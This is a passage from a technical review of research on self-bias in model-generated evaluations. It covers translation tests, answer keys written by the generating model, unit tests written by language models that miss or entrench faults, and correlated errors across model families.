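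Xu and colleagues describe this self-repair as a direct cause of self-bias, but it was rare. Their percentages imply that Gemini cleaned up 12 of its own 89 degenerate texts, while GPT cleaned up 8 of them and Claude 5. Of GPT's 23 degenerate texts, GPT and Gemini each cleaned up 4 and Claude 5, so GPT had no advantage on its own texts. Yet GPT had the largest self-bias from writing alone, so self-repair probably didn't cause that bias.

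Degenerate texts, such as one word repeated fifty times, are also invalid tests because nobody needs them translated. Anyone who checked the inputs would discard these texts, which would remove one possible source of bias.

The experiment with more varied texts is better evidence. From each model's 200 texts, the team picked the 50 most similar to the model's other texts, the 50 least similar, and 50 at random. MetricX scored the translations.

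| Texts used | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 most alike | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| 50 at random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| 50 least alike | −0.170 | −0.195 | +0.045 |

The bias fell steadily for all three models as the texts became more varied, and the difference between the first and last rows was statistically significant for each. The paper describes the effect as more modest for Claude, but by these figures Claude's bias changed the most, while most of the bias remained for Gemini and GPT. When the models also judged the translations, variety made no significant difference for GPT, and Claude's bias shrank only from −0.685 to −0.600.

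Part of the bias came from how the prompt set up the task. In the main experiment, each model wrote a text and its translation. When Xu and colleagues asked for only the text, translation quality dropped, especially for Gemini. They infer that a model avoids writing things it can't translate when it also has to supply the translation. Such omissions create blind spots, because the test loses the sentences its author would fail on. But the bias remained when the models wrote only the texts and judged the results. On Bemba, it was −0.515 for Gemini, −0.253 for GPT and −0.763 for Claude.

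### Near-perfect scores in Chinese

Self-bias was much smaller when the models wrote in English. For translation from English into Bemba or Aymara, no model's self-bias exceeded 0.15 in either direction, even when that model was also the judge. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the models' command of English. All three wrote varied English texts, without narrow habits that a translator could exploit.

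This may also explain why Zouhar and colleagues found no discernible self-bias in their translation tests. Their generator worked on English texts, mostly starting from text people wrote. Zouhar and Xu worked on both studies, so the different results probably don't come from a disagreement about what counts as bias.

Repetitive writing can't be the whole explanation, though. When the models only judged translations of human-written texts, they favoured their own translations into English but hardly favoured their own translations out of it. The judging must also differ between the two directions, perhaps because a model recognises its own style more easily in English than in Bemba.

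When both languages are widely used, the test can be too easy to reveal bias. On Chinese-to-English tests, all the average scores were between 5.5 and 6 out of 6. Each model still gave itself the highest score, but GPT beat the runner-up on its own test by only 0.001. When every translation gets nearly full marks, a biased test and a fair one give almost the same result, so a small measured bias may mean only that the test was too easy.

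Xu and colleagues also tried open-ended questions of the kind people put to chatbots. Gemini's self-bias was −0.018 in English and −0.385 in Bemba, which fits their explanation. GPT's was about as large in English (−0.205) as in Bemba (−0.218), which fits neither their explanation nor their statement that self-bias is near zero in widely used languages.

Self-bias matters less when the models differ greatly in quality. The same three models ranked three weaker open models on Bemba, and each put Gemma 3 first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 third. A bias of a quarter of a place is too small to reverse a lead of half a place or more.

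### Wrong answers that the author repeats

Unlike translation tests, most benchmarks have an answer key, and a model that writes the questions often writes the key too. *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, posted May 2025) measured how much this adds to a model's advantage on its own tests. Seven models each wrote tests in mathematics and language understanding: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

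Tests differ in difficulty, so raw accuracy can't be compared between them. Yuan and colleagues therefore divided a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test:

relative performance = model's accuracy / average accuracy of the reference models.

Self-bias is then

relative performance on the model's own test − relative performance on a human-written test.

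Suppose a model scores 66% on its own test, where the reference models average 60%, and 50% on the human-written test, where they also average 50%. Its relative performance is 1.10 on the first and 1.00 on the second, so its self-bias is 0.10. A positive value means that the model does relatively better on its own test, whereas in the translation study a negative value means this.

The human-written tests were two well-known benchmarks, MATH and MMLU-Pro. Average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. To find the causes, Yuan and colleagues changed one ingredient at a time and compared the result with the human-written test:

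- *Language style.* The model rewords the human-written questions, and the human-written answers stay as they are.
- *Question domain.* The model writes the questions, but a human rewords them and supplies the answers.
- *Wrong labels.* The questions stay as people wrote them, and the model supplies the answers.

| Source of bias | Mathematics | Share | Language understanding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
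| Wrong labels | 0.0921 | 67% | 0.0545 | 80% |
| Question domain | 0.0247 | 18% | 0.0077 | 11% |
| Language style | 0.0205 | 15% | 0.0061 | 9% |
| Sum of the three | 0.1373 | 100% | 0.0683 | 100% |
| Self-bias measured directly | 0.1032 | | 0.0575 | |

The three sources add up to more than the self-bias itself, so they must overlap or partly cancel when they occur together. The percentages are shares of their sum. Wrong labels are still clearly the largest source, contributing several times as much as either of the others.

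Wrong labels favour the author because a model tends to make the same mistake twice. If it wrongly believes that the answer to a question is 12, it puts 12 in the key and later answers 12. The test marks this as correct, and marks a better model's right answer as wrong. Yuan and colleagues prove that this happens on average under simple assumptions. Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y to a question, and let T be the number of models. If labelling and answering are separate draws from the same probabilities, then

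average agreement with own labels − average agreement with labels from a random model = (1 / 2T²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))².

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if all the models answer the same way. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and one model gives the first answer 90% of the time while another gives it 40% of the time. They agree with their own labels 67% of the time on average, but with a randomly chosen model's labels only 54.5% of the time. Neither figure depends on which answer is right. The result holds for the average over models, so an individual model can agree more often with another model's labels than with its own.

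The second ingredient is a weak point in the decomposition because it needs a person to reword and answer every generated question. Yuan and colleagues considered that impractical and used OpenAI's o3-mini instead of human annotators. It is more capable than most of the seven models, but it makes mistakes and has its own style. It also comes from the same company as two of them, so the figure for question domain may include some shared errors. The other two ingredients used real human labels or questions.

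The human-written benchmarks also favored some models, which did relatively worse on nearly all the generated tests than on the human-written one. A statistical check suggested that two of the seven models had already learned from MATH and four from MMLU-Pro. That would raise their scores on the human-written test and make their self-bias look too small. It would also raise the reference average on that test and make the other models' self-bias look too large.

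### When people or programs supply the answers

Yuan and colleagues reduced self-bias by combining tests from several generators, but benchmark builders can also try to reduce it by taking the answers from a source other than the model. *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark about human movement in video, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to write the questions and also tests it. To limit the bias, *SOMA* has Gemini only fill in fixed templates and uses rules to derive the right and wrong options from existing annotations. *SOMA* does not measure how well these precautions work.

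Models seem to have little advantage on tests they wrote themselves when both the answers and the grading come from outside sources. *ProMQA* (2024), in which people verified the generated questions and answers and graded the results by hand, found no sign that models scored higher on questions they had generated. However, the models wrote the questions from text alone and answered them using pictures as well, which may have weakened any advantage.

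*Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence. In January 2026, twelve models each wrote 35 questions, answered all 420, and marked one another's answers from 1 to 10 with the names hidden. The paper compared each model's score on its own questions with its score on the other models' questions, leaving out the marks that models gave themselves. On average, models scored 0.039 points higher on their own questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.41 points higher on its own, while Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.47 points lower. Such differences could easily be chance, because each model wrote only 35 questions and many were near-duplicates.

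The same study supports the finding that judging is the larger problem. Most models gave their own answers higher marks than other models gave those answers. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark with known answers, marks from other models correlated with accuracy at 0.90, compared with 0.54 for models' marks of their own answers.

Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCodeBench*, looked for a similar bias in programming problems. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the problems, DeepSeek-R1 screened out flawed ones, and running the reference solutions produced the expected outputs. The team tracked five models' scores during the screening. Removing flawed problems raised DeepSeek-R1's score by 7.5 points, but it also raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 7.0 and o3's by 6.8. DeepSeek-V3's score rose by only 5.9. Chou and colleagues judge the bias minimal. But DeepSeek-V3 had already written the problems when the tracking began,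 so the comparison covers only the screening and can't show whether writing the problems gave it an advantage. They also point out that companies increasingly train models on one another's outputs, which makes bias towards one family harder to measure.

### Tests that are easier for every model

All these measures compare the model that wrote the test with other models. If the test is too easy for all of them, the comparison doesn't show this, so self-bias can be close to zero even though the test misses a great deal.

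In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) report a clear example. They had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two reading tests and compared them with the human-written originals. One of the tests, DROP, asks questions that require counting or arithmetic with facts from a passage. The scores below, out of 100, measure how closely a model's answers match the correct ones.

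| Tested system | Human-written questions | GPT-4-Turbo's questions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 23.1 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 17.9 |

The model that wrote the test gained 22.5 points, and the other four gained 20.4 on average. A measure of self-bias would include only the difference of about 2 points. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the second test, about the meaning of negated statements, but had no advantage on it. It gained 3 points, while GPT-4o gained 14.

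Quality checks didn't reveal the problem. Researchers in language processing often preferred the generated questions and edits because they followed the instructions more closely. Gill and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because generated questions follow systematic patterns or lack the creativity of human ones. The way the questions were collected may also contribute. The people who wrote DROP had to find questions that defeated an older model, and Gill and colleagues kept a generated question only if at least two of three people agreed on its answer, which removes some hard cases.

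If the concern is shared blind spots, this kind of leniency may be more worrying than self-bias. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, and a question that none of them would write is missing from all their tests. Comparing each model with its peers can't reveal the gap. But an easy test doesn't prove that the models share a blind spot, because the missing questions might be harder versions of questions the models already get wrong on the test.

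Both effects also appear in tests of search engines, which require a set of queries and labels for how relevant each document is to each query. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) studied a collection with 51 real queries, 18 written by GPT-4 and 13 by an older model, T5. People and GPT-4 had both labelled the documents. Search systems of nearly every type scored higher on the synthetic queries. GPT-4's labels raised scores further, by about 0.21 on a common measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1.

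Rahmani and colleagues' evidence that synthetic collections favour related systems is more mixed. GPT-4's labels gave systems built on GPT models a small extra advantage of 0.032 on one measure, but no significant advantage on the other. They also report that GPT-4's queries favoured GPT-based systems, but this claim is based on plots for 18 queries, because their statistical model didn't include a term for the combination of query source and system type. The order of the systems changed less than their scores, so a synthetic collection may be good enough for choosing between search engines even if it overstates how well they work.

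### When the model rewrites an existing input

A metamorphic test needs no answer key from the generator, so it has no direct counterpart to wrong labels, the largest source of bias in Yuan and colleagues' study. The question domain also matters little if the source inputs come from real use. Any remaining bias would come mainly from the style of the rewriting.

To isolate the effect of language style, Yuan and colleagues had a model reword human-written questions and kept the original answers. Testers do the same when they use a language model as a transformation. The model that reworded the questions had an advantage of 0.02 in mathematics and 0.006 in language understanding. These effects are small, but they may be larger for other inputs, because the numbers and answer options in exam questions limit what rewording can change. The experiment also measured accuracy rather than consistency,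 which is what a metamorphic test measures.

If rewording a test input changes its correct label and nobody notices, the test can favour the model that did the rewording, much as a wrong entry in an answer key favours the model that wrote the key. Suppose a model takes "sick" to be a complaint, and a tester asks it to reword the review "That concert was dreadful" without changing the meaning. It writes "That concert was sick", which most readers would take as praise. The same model then labels both sentences negative and passes because its labels match, although the second is wrong. A model that knows the slang correctly labels the second sentence positive and fails.

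Even a few such cases can distort a comparison. Suppose two sentiment classifiers are equally robust, each failing on 4% of the rewrites that keep their label, and one of them also wrote the tests. Suppose also that 5% of the rewrites change the label. On those, the classifier that wrote the tests keeps its old answer 90% of the time because it misclassified its own rewrite, while the other keeps its old answer only 20% of the time.

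| | Author of the tests | Other classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reported on unchanged labels | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Failures reported on changed labels | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| All failures reported | 4.3% | 7.8% |
| Wrong answers that pass on changed labels | 4.5% | 1.0% |

The other classifier appears almost twice as fragile, although all its extra failures are false alarms. The misunderstandings of the model that wrote the tests go unreported, and they outnumber its reported failures. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how often a model keeps its old answer after accidentally changing an input's meaning.

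## Do tests written by a model catch faults in its own code?

Self-bias raises a model's score on its own tests, but measuring it doesn't show how many faults those tests miss. Counting the missed faults requires knowing where they are, which takes a lot of hand labelling for a translator or a sentiment classifier. Programs are much easier to study. If researchers have a correct program for the same task as one written by a language model, they can run both on any input and treat every difference in output as a fault in the model's program. They can then check which of the model's own tests would have caught it.

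The tests in this section check ordinary programs rather than neural networks. Each program has a written task description and usually one right output for each input. A test writer can also read its source code, whereas a reader can learn almost nothing from a steering model's weights about how it handles snow. The detection rates below therefore don't carry over to generated images or reviews. But a model's tendency to repeat its own mistakes, which skewed the answer keys in Yuan and colleagues' study, may carry over.

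### The right input with the wrong answer

A test input t triggers a fault if the faulty program's output, f(t), differs from the correct program's output, p(t). To detect the fault, the test must trigger it and have an expected output that differs from f(t).

Model-written tests can trigger a fault without detecting it. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, collected faulty programs from five language models. They discarded the faults that almost any test would reveal and kept only the hardest of the rest for each task, leaving 6,066 faults. Model-written test suites triggered between 32% and 39% of these, depending on how the team selected the tests, but detected only 1–2%. The suites often contained an input that triggered the fault, but the expected output matched the faulty program's output, so the test passed.

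### 14% or 25%

One likely reason is that the model could see the faulty program when it wrote the tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much this matters. Five small or older models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote ten solutions to each task in three sets of Python problems. The researchers kept solutions that ran but gave wrong answers, and dropped any that failed more than half of the reference tests. For each task, they used the remaining solution that failed the fewest tests.

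Each model then wrote tests both in the conversation that contained the faulty program and in a new conversation where it saw only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one. Tests written in the original conversation detected about 14% of the faults, and tests written in the new one detected 25%. All five models did better in the new conversation, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

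A second experiment dropped the shared conversation and varied what the prompt contained. Tests based on the description alone detected 13.2 points more faults, on average, than tests based on the description and the code together. Adding the description to a prompt that already contained the code gained only 1.9 points. Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its own tests didn't close the gap, although self-checking raised Claude Haiku's output from 4,374 tests to 7,789. Even deliberately vague descriptions worked better than the original description plus the code.

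Tests written from the description often triggered fewer faults than the others but detected more. This suggests that seeing the code helped the models choose inputs but misled them about the right outputs. For a learned system, the closest equivalent is a judge that sees the system's answer before deciding on the right answer. Duan and colleagues avoided this in VLTest.

The 11-point gap is an effect of context rather than shared training, because the same model wrote the program and the tests in both conditions and only what it was shown changed. Shared training could help explain why even the independent tests missed 75% of the faults, but the researchers had also selected faults that were hard to find. They didn't try one model's tests on another model's programs, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

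### Swapping the test writers

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, did make that swap, in an analysis they added after seeing their main results. The programs they studied needed repair because an update to Python, Node.js or SQLite had changed how some function behaves. Each of four models read the release note, wrote up to three test inputs, and then repaired the program by choosing among prepared pieces of code. The old program, running on the old software, supplied the expected outputs, so a model's wrong idea of the right output couldn't hide a fault. The comparison therefore concerns only the choice of inputs, which is also the main thing a metamorphic tester wants from a generator.

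The table shows the percentage of each model's faulty repairs that passed the tests, on the 21 tasks for which each of the four models wrote at least one valid test. A lower percentage means the tests caught more of the faulty repairs.

| Tests written by | Repairs by GPT-5.6-luna | Repairs by Qwen3-8B | Repairs by gpt-oss-20b | Repairs by qwen3.6-35b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0.0 | 15.7 | 12.5 | 2.1 |
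| Qwen3-8B | 40.0 | 14.3 | 17.9 | 10.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.0 | 25.7 | 26.8 | 2.1 |
| qwen3.6-35b | 40.0 | 15.7 | 21.4 | 23.4 |

On average, 16.1% of faulty repairs passed tests written by the same model, and 18.7% passed tests written by a different one. Chen and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for a proper experiment, that the test writer's ability may matter more than its independence.

The average combines opposite results, though. A model's own tests were the worst of the four at catching its faults for gpt-oss-20b and qwen3.6-35b, but the best for the other two models. The figures are also noisy. In a separate run with the same prompt, GPT-5.6-luna's tests let through 2.9% of Qwen3-8B's faulty repairs instead of 15.7%. Some models may have a blind spot for their own faults, but this experiment is too small to establish it.

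For stronger models, choosing the input may also be harder than predicting the right output. In *VIBEPASS* (2026), which tested twelve models including Claude Opus 4.6, when a model found an input that exposed a fault, it also predicted the right output about 96% of the time. Wrong expected outputs, which Hamidi and colleagues found to be a major problem, may matter less as models improve.

### Model errors cluster, human errors spread

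Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* that test suites built mainly from model output missed a larger share of human faults than of model faults. They compared errors in model-written programs with errors in programs that people had submitted to online programming contests, using principal component analysis, which places similar patterns close together. The model errors formed a tight cluster, while the human errors spread out widely. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if a model's tests mostly missed the model's own kind of error.

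The next table gives detection rates for faulty human submissions to 270 contest problems, with 50 tests per problem. The last column is the percentage of problems for which the tests caught every known faulty submission.

| How the tests were made | Faulty submissions detected | Problems with none missed |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes inputs and expected outputs (TestChain) | 68.3% | 11.9% |
| A program mutates a few starting inputs (EvalPlus) | 71.1% | 15.2% |
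| Random inputs, with outputs from a correct program | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| A model studies human solutions and errors first (SAGA) | 90.6% | 32.6% |

SAGA is the team's own method. It uses some of the failed human attempts at each problem, so its score may be higher partly because those attempts included the kind of fault the team scored it on.

Adding more tests of the same kind helps less and less, because they tend to catch the same faults. Let p be the chance that a single test detects a given fault, and ρ the average correlation between one test's detections and another's. Ma and colleagues approximate the chance that at least one of n tests detects the fault as

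1 − (1 − p)^(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

If each test has a 10% chance of detecting the fault, 50 independent tests would detect it 99.5% of the time. With a correlation of only 0.05 between tests, they would detect it 78% of the time, and adding more tests could not raise this above 88%. This correlation limits a test suite even when the generator and the tested program have nothing in common.

Model-written tests may do better on model errors because those errors cluster. If many faulty programs go wrong in much the same way, one good test catches most of them, whereas scattered human errors need many different tests. Yet the same paper reports that models' solutions did substantially better on tests the models wrote themselves than on a contest site's official tests. Ma and colleagues also took model-written solutions that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a popular benchmark, and submitted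 them to the programming site LeetCode, which rejected 20% of those for medium problems and 40% for hard ones.

These findings are compatible because a model's tests can catch common model errors and still miss the rarer ones that matter once the common ones are gone. A high overall detection rate on model-written code therefore doesn't rule out a shared blind spot. The comparison with human errors is rough, because one set of faults may be harder to catch than the other, and contest entries come from many people, who would make more varied mistakes than a few models.

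Model-written tests can also be good at finding faults in human-written code. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), they detected 69% of 29 real bugs from Python projects, compared with 17.2% for the existing human-written tests. But the models worked from retrieved context, and the human tests were general-purpose. The comparison also puts existing tests at a disadvantage, because bugs they catch straight away are less likely to end up in a project's history.

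### Giving the tester the rules

Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, kept the test writer the same and varied the information it was given. They used small Python tasks whose short descriptions left out some edge cases. One function, for example, had to keep a number between two limits, and most testers working from the description didn't try a lower limit above the upper one. Three Claude models wrote the functions, and one of them, Sonnet 4.6, wrote all the tests.

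In the baseline, Sonnet saw the description and an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases. In the other condition, it also received the specification as a list of rules and wrote one test for each. A repair step then used the failing tests to correct the function, and the result was checked against hidden, hand-written tests. With the rules, all the functions ended up correct, compared with 62% in the baseline, and the gain was the same for each of the three models that wrote the functions.

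| Function written by | Faulty functions | Caught without the rules | Caught with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 11 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 7 | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 11 |

Without the rules, Sonnet caught fewer than half of its own faulty functions. It did even worse on Opus's, so the misses may not reflect a blind spot for its own work. With the rules, Sonnet caught all of its own faults.

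The rules helped mainly because of the information they contained, not because they were formatted as a list. Sonnet caught 27 of 30 faulty functions when given the same specification as a paragraph, but 2 when it had to plan its own list of cases from the description. The rules also prevented false alarms on three tasks with less obvious behaviour, where the baseline tests wrongly rejected correct code in 33% of checks and the tests based on rules never did.

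Some of this gain comes from the study's design, because the rules contained facts that the description left out. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid inputs, detection fell from 30 of 30 to 6. Even with a rule, a model can choose an input that misses the fault. For a rule that a size must be at least 1, Sonnet tested a size of 0, which the faulty function correctly rejected, and missed the fault at −1.

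Still, the experiment shows that independence can come from information as well as from a different model. For a learned system, that information might be labels written by people, or a metamorphic relation an engineer derived from physics or traffic law. A model can't easily supply this information alone. In the coding tasks, rules that a model worked out from the description recovered only part of the benefit.

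### How long a wrong test lasts

Many tools keep a generated test only if it passes on the current program. In *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, Mathews and Nagappan (2024) ran two such tools, CoverAgent and CoverUp, on faulty programs written by students. CoverAgent rejected 470 tests that would have revealed a bug, and CoverUp rejected 400, because those tests failed on the faulty program. Of the test suites the tools kept, 60% of CoverAgent's and 68% of CoverUp's passed on the faulty program and failed on a correct one.

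A test like that enforces the fault, because anyone who fixes the program makes the test fail. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied how long such tests last. They inserted small faults into 145 past changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects, and used only faults that the projects' own tests had missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the changed code. Depending on the project, 8–17% of the model's tests enforced the fault and only 2.4–4.8% revealed it. The method widened this gap, because the model revised each test until the test passed on the faulty code or the model ran out of attempts.

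Charoosaei and colleagues carried each fault and its test forward through up to 49 later changes. By the end, 83–91% of the enforcing tests still enforced their fault. Nearly all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code. This high survival rate is unsurprising, because nobody in the simulation fixes the fault or questions the test. More worryingly, the developers' own tests exposed the fault in only 6% of cases in Qiskit, 8% in pandas and 36% in SciPy. The faults were artificial, so these results show how long a wrong test survives, not how often a model repeats its own mistake.

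A wrong label in a stored test set could do similar damage to a machine-learning system, because developers may mistake a retrained model's correct answer for a new fault.

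## Does a different model supply the missing independence?

If a model's own tests miss some of its faults, another company's model could write the tests or judge the results instead. This works only if the two models tend to make different mistakes. Most of the evidence of this comes from models answering the same questions, which is a simpler job than making test inputs.

### The same wrong answers

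*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used three sets of model answers. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The leaderboard at Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, covered 349 models on 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models on 14,042. For the third set, 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairings.

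Two good models often agree because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore took the questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, each question has three wrong options, so random guesses would match a third of the time, but the models matched 60% of the time on average. On Hugging Face they matched 42% of the time, against 13% for random guesses. For the CVs, the team measured how far each model's ratings differed from human ones, and these differences had a correlation of about 0.65 between models. This is weaker evidence of shared errors, because an unusually harsh human rating makes every model look too generous.

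Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often when both erred, but only by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

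Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that adjusts for accuracy. It builds on error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced to compare image classifiers with people. Error consistency counts how often two classifiers are both right or both wrong, and compares this with chance. It treats two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores how confident the classifiers were. The newer measure fixes both problems:

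κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Let p₁(o) and p₂(o) be the probabilities that the two models give to option o. The observed agreement is the average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o), the chance that they would pick the same option. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities they give to the correct option. Then

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1).

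Suppose two models each give the correct option 80% probability on average, and every question has four options. The expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If the models pick the same option 80% of the time, κ is about 0.42. It would be 0 if the models were independent and 1 if they were identical and fully confident.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. κ rose strongly with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. But the formula for κ assumes that independent models spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. As models improve, more of the questions they still miss may have one very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Either would raise κ even without shared training.

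Correlated errors limit how much a tester gains from consulting more models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated quantities, and the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591. Under the formula that Ma and colleagues used for correlated tests, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), 30 models with that correlation are worth about 1.65 independent ones. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause, since removing suspect items changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically reported among people.

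These results apply most directly to models used as judges. Kim and colleagues marked other models against one model's answers, which overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers without a key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the team adjusted for the models' accuracy.

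### A different family or a better model

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether a model from another family makes a better checker. They had 15 openly available models from five families judge whether the same claims were true. The dangerous case is a false claim that both models accept, because nobody then has a reason to look at it again. If the models accept a share p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and r is the correlation between their errors, then

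shared error = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation.

To compare families, the team took each verdict from a probe, a simple classifier they trained to detect from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. They used mass-mean probes, which are based on the difference between the average activity on true claims and on false ones, and logistic probes, which fit a weight to each part of the activity.

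| Probe | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | Shared error, same family | Shared error, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation with both probes but barely changed the shared error. The choice of models partly explains this. Two families had only one model each, and these two models, which were less accurate than the others, appeared only in mixed pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, shared error with one probe was 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for mixed pairs. With the other probe, it was 8.4% for both. Mixing families therefore lowered shared error by at most about one percentage point, while shared error in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

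A model's accuracy can matter more than its family. For example, suppose the first model accepts 20% of false claims, and the correlation is 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families.

| Second model | False claims it accepts | Overlap if independent | Extra from correlation | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 4.0% | 5.8% | 9.8% |
| Different family | 20% | 4.0% | 4.2% | 8.2% |
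| Different family, less accurate | 25% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 2.0% | 4.3% | 6.3% |

Switching to a model from a different family helps if the new model is equally accurate. Most of that benefit disappears if the new model is slightly less accurate, and a clearly more accurate model from the same family works better than either model from a different family.

The study has two limits for testers. Its family comparison used probes trained on labelled claims, whereas a tester normally reads a model's written answer. The claims were also fixed in advance, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that another wrote.

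### What a vote removes

Ron and colleagues had better results from combining models. They gave the specification from Knight and Leveson's experiment to coding agents running on 23 models, which wrote programs in Python, Rust or Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 screening tests, and the team ran those programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

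The team then worked out the majority answer for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a group of three failed on 131.

Much of that improvement came from a single bad program. It failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all failures, and the other two members of its group nearly always outvoted it. Without it, single programs would have failed on about 173 inputs on average. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. The published averages imply that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on those same inputs, so a group failed whenever it contained two of them.

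The most common mistake was calculating the wrong circle. The specification requires a program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. Different agents made this mistake in all three programming languages. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same agent and 55% of pairs from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs.

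Yuan and colleagues mixed models to make tests rather than programs. Their remedy for self-bias, Silencer, uses seven generators that share topic lists, reword one another's questions and compare answers before settling on an answer key. Silencer then combines their tests, giving more weight to a generator whose results agree with those of the whole mixture.

To evaluate Silencer, the team scored a group of models on the generated tests and on human-written benchmarks, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, Silencer raised the average correlation from 0.655 to 0.833. In mathematics, with the better way of generating questions, the correlation began at 0.79. The changes to topics, wording and answers raised it to 0.84, mixing the generators' tests produced the largest gain, raising it to 0.92, and the weighting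 raised it to 0.94. Silencer used about 30% more tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for models.

The weighting could make a shared blind spot worse. If one generator covers a topic that all the others neglect, its results may disagree with the mixture for that reason, and Silencer would then give its tests less weight.

### Why the three results are compatible

A model makes some errors alone and shares others with most models. A vote removes errors that only one program makes, which is why the average fell in the experiment by Ron and colleagues while the 419 shared failures remained. Mixing generators reduces the advantage each model has on its own tests. But the shared error that Gorbett and colleagues measured includes only mistakes that both models make, so removing the errors a model makes alone would not change it.

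The three studies also compared different things. Gorbett and colleagues compared one pair of models with another pair, Ron and colleagues compared three programs with one, and Yuan and colleagues compared a mixture of generators with a single generator. Adding a second or third model can therefore help, even if choosing one from another company adds little.

Of these studies, only Silencer is about models making tests. Kim and colleagues studied models answering questions, Gorbett and colleagues studied models judging, Goel and colleagues studied both, and Ron and colleagues studied models writing programs. Silencer's measure can't detect a topic that all seven generators omit if the omission affects the tested models about equally.

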